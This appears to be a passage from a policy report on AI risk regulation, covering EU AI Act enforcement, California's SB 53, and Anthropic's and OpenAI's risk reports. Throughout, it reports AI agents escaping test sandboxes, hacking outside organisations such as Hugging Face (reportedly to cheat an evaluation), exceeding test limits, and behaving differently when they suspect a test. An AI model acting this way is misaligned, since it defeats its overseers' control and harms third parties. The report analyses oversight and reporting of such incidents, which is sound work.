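The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened a whistleblower channel, which could matter as much as Frances Haugen's leak did at Meta.

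The first serious test came from two incidents that summer, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response.

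The Commission has threatened stronger action. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In early December Bloomberg reported that officials were preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's reply that it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

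The legal outcome is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat them as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to them. The Code's signatories agree to assess risks continuously, including during development, but the full procedure is compulsory only before release and after certain later changes. If the exemption covers these incidents, a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months before it had to send the AI Office a Model Report.

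### Separate duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act has other rules for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, so a fairly simple product can qualify.

Article 9 requires the company that makes the system to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The company must consider intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce the residual risk to a level it judges acceptable.

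Article 27 applies to some of the organisations that use such systems, mainly public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that assess people for credit or for life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to the national regulator. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. Organisations will have to use the final version.

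| Duty | Who must carry it out | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| DSA risk assessment | Very large platforms and search engines | 2023 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Makers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

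The EU postponed the dates for high-risk systems in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Until the new dates arrive, companies can treat these assessments as preparation.

The voice-cloning company would have to manage the risks of its automated job interviewer under Article 9, because hiring is a high-risk use. A city council that used the interviewer to choose staff would also need a rights assessment under Article 27, but an ordinary private employer would not. If the interviewer ran on another company's large language model, Article 55 would apply to that model's maker.

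The false bank warning could easily go without a full assessment under these duties. It resembles what the Code calls harmful manipulation, since it deceives a large population, but the voice-cloning company does not make a model with systemic risk, so Article 55 does not require it to assess the danger. The maker of the underlying model might consider the danger only in general terms, without knowing that one customer's account can place hundreds of thousands of calls.

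### Would the Code have exposed TikTok's 5% limit?

If the Code had applied to TikTok's screen-time tools, the company would have had to do more than list them. It would have had to describe their limitations and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. An honest answer would have been hard to give without the 1.5% figure for screen-time breaks. On paper, the Code corrects much of the weakness that Chapman and Steinberg found.

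The 5% limit might still have stayed hidden. A signatory must explain how it decided to release a model, but the Code doesn't clearly require it to say whether managers limited a safeguard to protect revenue. An AI company could set a similar limit by telling engineers that a filter for weapons questions may block no more than 0.1% of ordinary requests. That might be reasonable, since turning away chemistry students is a real drawback. But a regulator can't judge the filter properly without knowing the limit, and the AI Office could start asking about such limits in its requests.

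Each company also chooses its own scenarios, most of its tests and the level of risk it will accept. An open letter to EU leaders in November, described by Uuk, complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. The experts who drafted the Code had recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. A Model Report could contain hundreds of pages of test results, and a small team supervising several developers will struggle to repeat more than a few of the tests.

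Confidentiality makes this shortage more serious. Researchers found the gaps in the platforms' assessments by comparing two sets of public documents, and nobody outside the AI Office will be able to do the same with full Model Reports. To partly make up for this, the Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to their models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But a developer doesn't have to offer this access if its model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, and the evaluators don't see the full Model Report.

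The EU could let approved researchers read Model Reports under strict conditions, since the DSA already gives approved researchers access to some of the platforms' internal data. The researchers could then check whether a developer's report matches its public summary, without waiting for the documents to come out in a lawsuit.

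## California's law on catastrophic risk assessments

Under the European rules, a developer might run a dangerous model internally for months before having to send a regulator a full report. California requires large developers to report on this period of internal use too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically about the safety of the most capable models.

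SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Critics had objected to that bill's new liability for harms caused by AI and to its requirement that developers build in a way to shut down their models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before passing it by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

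### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, and all of the fines, apply only to large developers.

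Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
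- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's expert help with a weapon even if a person does everything else, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful oversight. If a criminal breaks into a power grid himself, with a model advising him at each step, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. The European Code covers such attacks. The false bank warning from the earlier example would also fall outside California's definition, because a fraudster directs the calls.

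### Three documents

Every large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from its internal use of models. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

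The act indirectly requires a company to look for risks, by making it describe in a framework how it assesses them and penalising it for not doing what it described. It does not separately order the company to test for any particular danger. If the framework clearly called for an assessment, a team that skipped it to meet a launch date would be breaking the law as well as an internal rule.

The second document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. All frontier developers must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can include this information in its system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model.

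Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. A company that has not assessed these risks has no summary to send, but it may have broken its own framework by not assessing them.

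### How the act changes the reasons for silence

SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An engineer can therefore write down exactly how an attack worked without expecting the public to read it. But the duty to keep originals covers only redactions, so if a manager softens a finding before anyone drafts the public report, the law does not require the company to keep the blunter version.

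SB 53 exempts internal-use summaries, incident reports and employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors can't use that law to get them from the state. This should ease companies' worries about reputation, but it does much less to ease worries about lawsuits. Like Europe's confidentiality rule, the exemption doesn't protect the company's own copies, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the hospital privilege that would.

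The law gives lawyers a new reason to worry about understating risk. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt, and the easiest way to prove good faith is to produce the test results that support a reassuring statement. A developer that says nothing is harder to punish, though leaving out a bad result could make a summary misleading.

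The whistleblower rules make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about a danger. A large developer must let staff who handle these risks report dangers anonymously within the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports with its directors and officers at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. Frontier developers of any size may not prevent such employees from taking a serious concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, or punish them for doing so. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

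These protections cover only "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A programmer who discovers a danger by accident may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. SB 53's own protections do not cover disclosures to newspapers.

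Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Every large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The earlier invented example assumed $200 million in punitive damages for a company that recorded a danger and ignored it. A lawyer comparing the two figures would still fear a jury award more, although fines for several violations can add up and a public lawsuit by the state also harms the company.

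### One finding, from the engineer's screen to the public

Suppose that on 10 February an engineer at a large developer asks an unreleased model to look for weak points in the company's own network. The model finds an unknown flaw in remote-access software that hundreds of water utilities also use. Without being asked, it then writes a program that would let an attacker shut off their pumps. The engineer stops there, nobody is hurt, and the model has not hidden anything.

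A manager who wanted to avoid more work could argue that this is not a catastrophic risk under the act, because a person was supervising the model. The engineer could answer that a model able to write the attack might also be able to run it alone, and that the company should find out. Whether the company must do so depends on its framework. A commitment to a new assessment within two weeks of finding any unexpected attack ability would require one, but a commitment to "monitor emerging risks" would let the manager file the engineer's note and do nothing more.

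In this case the company does the assessment. The model completes the attack in three of ten trials while working alone on a copy of a utility's network, and the company restricts access to 20 employees.

| Date | Document | What it contains | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Engineer's note | The flaw, the prompts and the attack program | Colleagues, and anyone who later obtains it through a lawsuit or subpoena |
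| 24 February | Risk assessment | Three successes in ten trials, and the new access limit | Managers, and the same outsiders |
| 25 February, 15 days after discovery | Incident report | Nothing, because the act does not require one | Nobody |
| 31 March | Internal-use summary | "Increased ability to attack networks; access restricted" | Emergency office staff who need to know |
| 1 June, on release | Transparency report | A summary of the assessment and its result, with details of the flaw redacted | The public |
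| The following January | State's yearly report on incidents | Nothing about this case | Legislature and governor |

The public learns of the danger almost four months after the engineer does, and only because the company releases the model. SB 53 would not have required a transparency report if the company had kept the model for its own use, and it does not require anyone to warn the water utilities.

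The finding is most likely to be understated in the March summary. European regulators get test results and random samples with a Model Report, but the California office gets a summary, so the company can write "increased ability" instead of "three of ten". The attorney general could sue if that wording was misleading. But the act's rule on passing reports to other agencies mentions only incident reports and employees' reports, so the attorney general might not learn of the summary without a tip from the engineer.

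Small changes to the story would change the deadlines. A critical safety incident usually involves damage on the catastrophic scale, or injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model or a developer loses control of it. Deception can qualify without any of these harms. If the model had secretly disabled the company's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have had 15 days to report it. If the model had escaped, injured a plant worker and put others in immediate danger, the company would have had 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. If it had escaped and done $900 million of damage without hurting or deceiving anyone, the act would not have required a report.

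New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has a single 72-hour reporting deadline, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California would allow 15 days for the disabled monitoring and 24 hours for the injured worker. A short deadline gives lawyers less time to soften a report, but also gives engineers less time to work out what happened. California eases the problem for engineers by letting a company amend its report later. CSIS also notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, so an engineer in New York would need to find it in other laws.

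### The Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI breakout, which the European Commission has also asked about, tested the reporting threshold within months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the agents were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation.

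The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). But the office of state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). The rule on deception leaves some room for doubt because, although the agents were taking part in an evaluation, OpenAI had presumably not designed it to make them escape.

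California pursued OpenAI by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of their escape for weeks, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations.

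The state still has to prove these allegations. They concern OpenAI's honesty as well as safety, because the complaint says the company assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. However, the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still be relevant.

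The act has required confidential internal-use summaries since January, but outsiders cannot judge how well these filings work because they can't see how many the emergency office has received or how frank they are. The office's first yearly report on incidents and the attorney general's first report on whistleblowers are both due from 1 January 2027, and both will contain only anonymised totals. If the best-known incident of 2026 fell below the threshold, the first incident report may contain little.

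### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden, or pre-empted, California's act or New York's. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the White House has instead set out a self-regulatory framework for companies to adopt. Because that framework is voluntary, it does not override state law.

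SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

The most serious criticism of SB 53 is that the state will judge each company by a standard the company writes itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the act provides only "disclosure of intentions".

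The wording of the act leaves room for weak promises. A framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic, a word that the writer of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, who supports the law, also puts in quotation marks. Consider two frameworks for the invented developer:

- "We evaluate cyber capabilities and apply appropriate safeguards."
- "Before more than 100 employees use a model, we give it 40 hacking tasks. If it completes ten without help, we restrict access within a day."

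The attorney general could prove a breach of the second promise with a test log and an access list, but to prove a breach of the first would have to persuade a court that some safeguard was not "appropriate". If the careful company makes ten promises like the second, and each has a 5% chance of being broken in a given year, it has about a 40% chance of at least one violation that year, while the vague company has almost no chance of one. A lawyer who considered only SB 53 would therefore recommend the vague version.

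Supporters reply that SB 53 is an improvement because the state can now enforce developers' public promises. Developers used to publish frameworks voluntarily and could abandon them without explanation. They must now follow what they publish and publicly justify any material change. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, written by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), adds that governments lack the evidence to write good rules and that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to collect that evidence.

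The reply is convincing about detailed promises that companies have already made, since weakening one now attracts attention, but it does not explain why a company would make specific promises in the first place. Some pressure to do so comes from outside the act. Most of the large developers have signed the European Code, which calls for measurable limits, and a company that publishes a vague framework in California invites comparison with its rivals.

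The evidence the state gathers also depends on the reporting threshold. If the state receives reports only of deaths, injuries, billion-dollar losses and some kinds of deception, it will learn little from near misses, which taught aviation a great deal. Ziosi and colleagues say California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, one on independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety and the other on a register of AI auditors. In November his administration recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, as announced in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State standards would give companies much less reason to be vague, though a standard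 could be out of date within a year.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to go further and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This requirement would have covered the period when OpenAI's own agents escaped. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an expert who suspects that the cost of such monitoring would also hold back smaller competitors. OpenAI may have wanted both to catch serious incidents and to hinder those competitors.

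In December Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Legislators can take up the bill in January. The disclosure rule would fill an obvious gap. The lower threshold is a harder choice, because it would add ordinary fatal accidents to assessments meant for disasters. A company might then spend most of its assessment on the accidents, which are easier to imagine and measure.

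## Anthropic's and OpenAI's published reports on dangerous models

California law requires each large developer to follow the safety framework it wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, well before that law, and both issue a system card with each major model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are longer and each cover several models, including some it has not released.

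Both companies sell the capabilities that these documents warn about. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model was the company's most capable broad release and, in the next sentence, that it had reached the top danger rating for cyberattacks. People who defend computer networks will pay for a model that finds security flaws, so a developer loses little by disclosing that ability. Admitting that a model ignores its limits, or that a safeguard had a flaw, is more damaging to the developer and therefore better evidence of candour.

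### What "low" and "Critical" measure

In November 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend. Two months earlier OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

The labels "Critical" and "Low" describe different things. "Critical" describes what Astra could do with the right tools and access if nothing stopped it, while "Low" is Anthropic's estimate of the risk that remains after accounting for how the model tends to behave and the safeguards around it. A chemical plant can be critical by the first measure because its tanks would kill thousands if they burst, and low by the second because they are unlikely to burst.

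The companies also track different dangers. Anthropic's risk reports cover four:

- misalignment in settings where the model could do great damage;
- automation of AI research, which could speed up progress faster than anyone can manage;
- help with making known chemical or biological weapons;
- help with inventing new ones.

Anthropic tests for cyberattacks by criminals in another chapter of its system cards, rather than as a separate item on this list. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a critic's long commentary, shows this in its outline. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Neither list includes large-scale manipulation, which both companies must assess under the European code they signed.

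### Who writes the reports and who can object

Anthropic's staff draft its risk reports. In a 2025 pilot, they sent the draft to an internal group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2025) says it cut some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Both reviewers could read the missing text, and Anthropic asked them whether the cuts were appropriate. Readers of the public version can't tell whether a passage was cut because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

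Since February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has included procedures for making redactions, choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Anthropic sets both the tests and the thresholds for passing them, and it can rewrite the policy, so it should at least announce when it changes a threshold. It did so at the start of its August risk report, which listed the policy changes made since February, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for new weapons.

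Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February called the first threat "sabotage", but by August the name had become "misalignment in high-stakes settings". This change of wording is harder to judge. The new name sounds milder, but it may also be more accurate, since a model can do damage without any deliberate plan.

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches until he resigned in October 2026. Under the company's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Senior leaders then decide, and the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI may redact or summarise its results to protect safety or its intellectual property, and it decides when a launch needs outside testing. Outsiders therefore need an invitation from OpenAI to challenge a rating before release.

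### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic set out its reasoning most fully in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, it updated this argument instead of starting again. The part on misalignment rests on eight claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm unnoticed.
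2. Flaws that Anthropic already knows about would probably do little harm.
3. A severe hidden flaw that affects most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely.
4. A severe hidden flaw that appears only in certain situations would probably do little harm.
5. If a known or situational flaw did begin to lead to catastrophe, monitoring and other controls would probably stop it.
6. The controls are "somewhat likely" to stop even a pervasive hidden flaw.
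7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately built a flaw into a model is low.

Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the third claim, because the company is noticeably less confident in the controls that would have to work if that claim were false. It supports the claim with four things: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests.

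Some invented numbers illustrate how such an argument can support a rating of "low", and how it can fail. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a severe hidden flaw, a 10% chance that a model with the flaw could act unnoticed, and a 40% chance that the controls would then fail. Multiplying these gives a 0.08% chance of catastrophe. But all three estimates depend partly on how the model behaves in tests. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, all three are too low. Raising them to 10%, 30% and 60% gives a 1.8% chance, more than 20 times the first result.

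Anthropic acknowledges this weakness, listing among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger covert abilities. It also included Claude's own review of the assessment, which is interesting but can hardly count as an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

The rating rose in August from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Seven weeks earlier, on 25 June, 16 days after launching Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of its system card, which gave the risk as "low" where the detailed section gave "very low".

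ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page document, points out a less noticed change. Anthropic also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons upwards, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its automated filters that it had previously missed. A company writing only to reassure customers would have had good reason to leave that out.

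### The unfavourable results for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 would stay inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

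This is a large improvement if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for cases where the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs of this suspicion. A score of 6 or more meant that the suspicion had shaped a choice the model made. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Its writer complains that Anthropic barely estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour,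 or in which direction.

The missing estimate could change how Mythos 5.2 compares with Mythos 5. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Mythos 5.2 never reaches outside the sandbox when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 43% of scenarios, its rate in the remaining scenarios is 5.4%, still far lower than Mythos 5's. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If that figure applied to the sandbox, the rate in the remaining 4% would be about 78%, twice that of Mythos 5.

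The true figure is probably much nearer the low end. Neither percentage comes from the sandbox test, and a model can identify a situation as a possible test without acting any differently. Opus 5.5 recognised tests less often than Mythos 5.2 but had almost the same sandbox result, which is mildly reassuring. Even so, readers who know only the 3.1% figure can't judge how reliable it is.

The decisions about the other threats are also open to dispute. In an exercise with biology experts, graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. Unless Anthropic specifies a score, the threshold can rise with each new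 model.

He disagreed outright about automated research. Anthropic had justified releasing Opus 5.5 in September partly by saying that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Days before Mythos 5.2 launched, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central estimate is below 2, but the range extends well above it, and a threshold meant to give early warning should arguably count as crossed when nobody can rule out that it has been. OpenAI took that approach with Astra.

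### What outside reviewers changed

METR had the clearest effect on the 2025 pilot. Anthropic reported that several rounds of revision with METR and its own Stress-Testing team had led it to "substantially revise" its threat models, which describe how a model could cause a catastrophe. Both reviewers agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the overall level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

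METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the discussion of automated research in the February 2026 report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on this private evidence, so that readers would know what they had to take on trust.

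Preparing for outside review also led Anthropic to an incident it had missed. In July the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff preparing transcripts for METR in August found a fourth case, from January, in a set that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its staff might not have found the fourth case if they had not had to prepare the files for METR.

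The UK institute found a separate problem with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of the institute's 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute published its account in August, and Anthropic published its study in October. An outside tester who can publish without the company's permission makes it hard for the company to understate what happened.

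METR had less independence when it tested Mythos 5.2 before release. It worked unpaid, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) explained that it drafted its summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. METR judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. Its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch. METR pointed readers to its later assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

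### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, before it had a final answer, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, which was still unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and the judgement of experts. A lawyer worried about discovery would probably have preferred a few more weeks of testing before the company put that conclusion in writing.

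OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out how to use them to break into a wide range of well-defended systems, largely on its own. Under the April 2025 framework, a model rated "High", one level below, needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model also needs them during development, because it could do damage while still inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face that July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, had shown that this was a practical concern.

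OpenAI responded with new restrictions, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies and closer monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Before the release, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first, and that it would later widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It released Astra to the public on 3 September, four weeks after the warning. Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that the rating had led OpenAI to delay public access, though the delay can't have been long if it began with the August warning.

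The "Critical" rating therefore did not prevent release. OpenAI released a model to the public with its most dangerous abilities restricted, and judged that its safeguards made this acceptable. Its reasons for that judgement deserve at least as much scrutiny as the rating, because the safety of the release depends on the safeguards working.

The UK institute supported the rating in December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). With safeguards off, both models compromised the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results support OpenAI's description of what the model can do,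 but the institute didn't test the safeguards on the public version, and its results came three months after people had started using that version.

OpenAI has kept revising Astra's system card since the launch. According to the change log in OpenAI (2026), the company noted on 22 September that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and put Astra's new results in an appendix. A week later it added an appendix about "dots", agents powered by Astra that run continuously and can act for their users. The dated entries are good practice because readers can see what changed. They also show how quickly a card written for one model came to cover an agent product built on it.

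### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published Robinson's essay on why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with leading the safety reports for 12 launches, so few people were better placed to know whether they were honest.

The former OpenAI safety staffer's main complaint was about pace. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him praising his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. He blamed a broken culture rather than a missing rule.

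Robinson also objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The method works tolerably well when a failure is an offensive answer that engineers can fix quickly, but it is much harder to defend when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

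Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where a single human mistake should not be able to cause a disaster. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Anthropic's four incidents suggest that his criticism also applies to Anthropic. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

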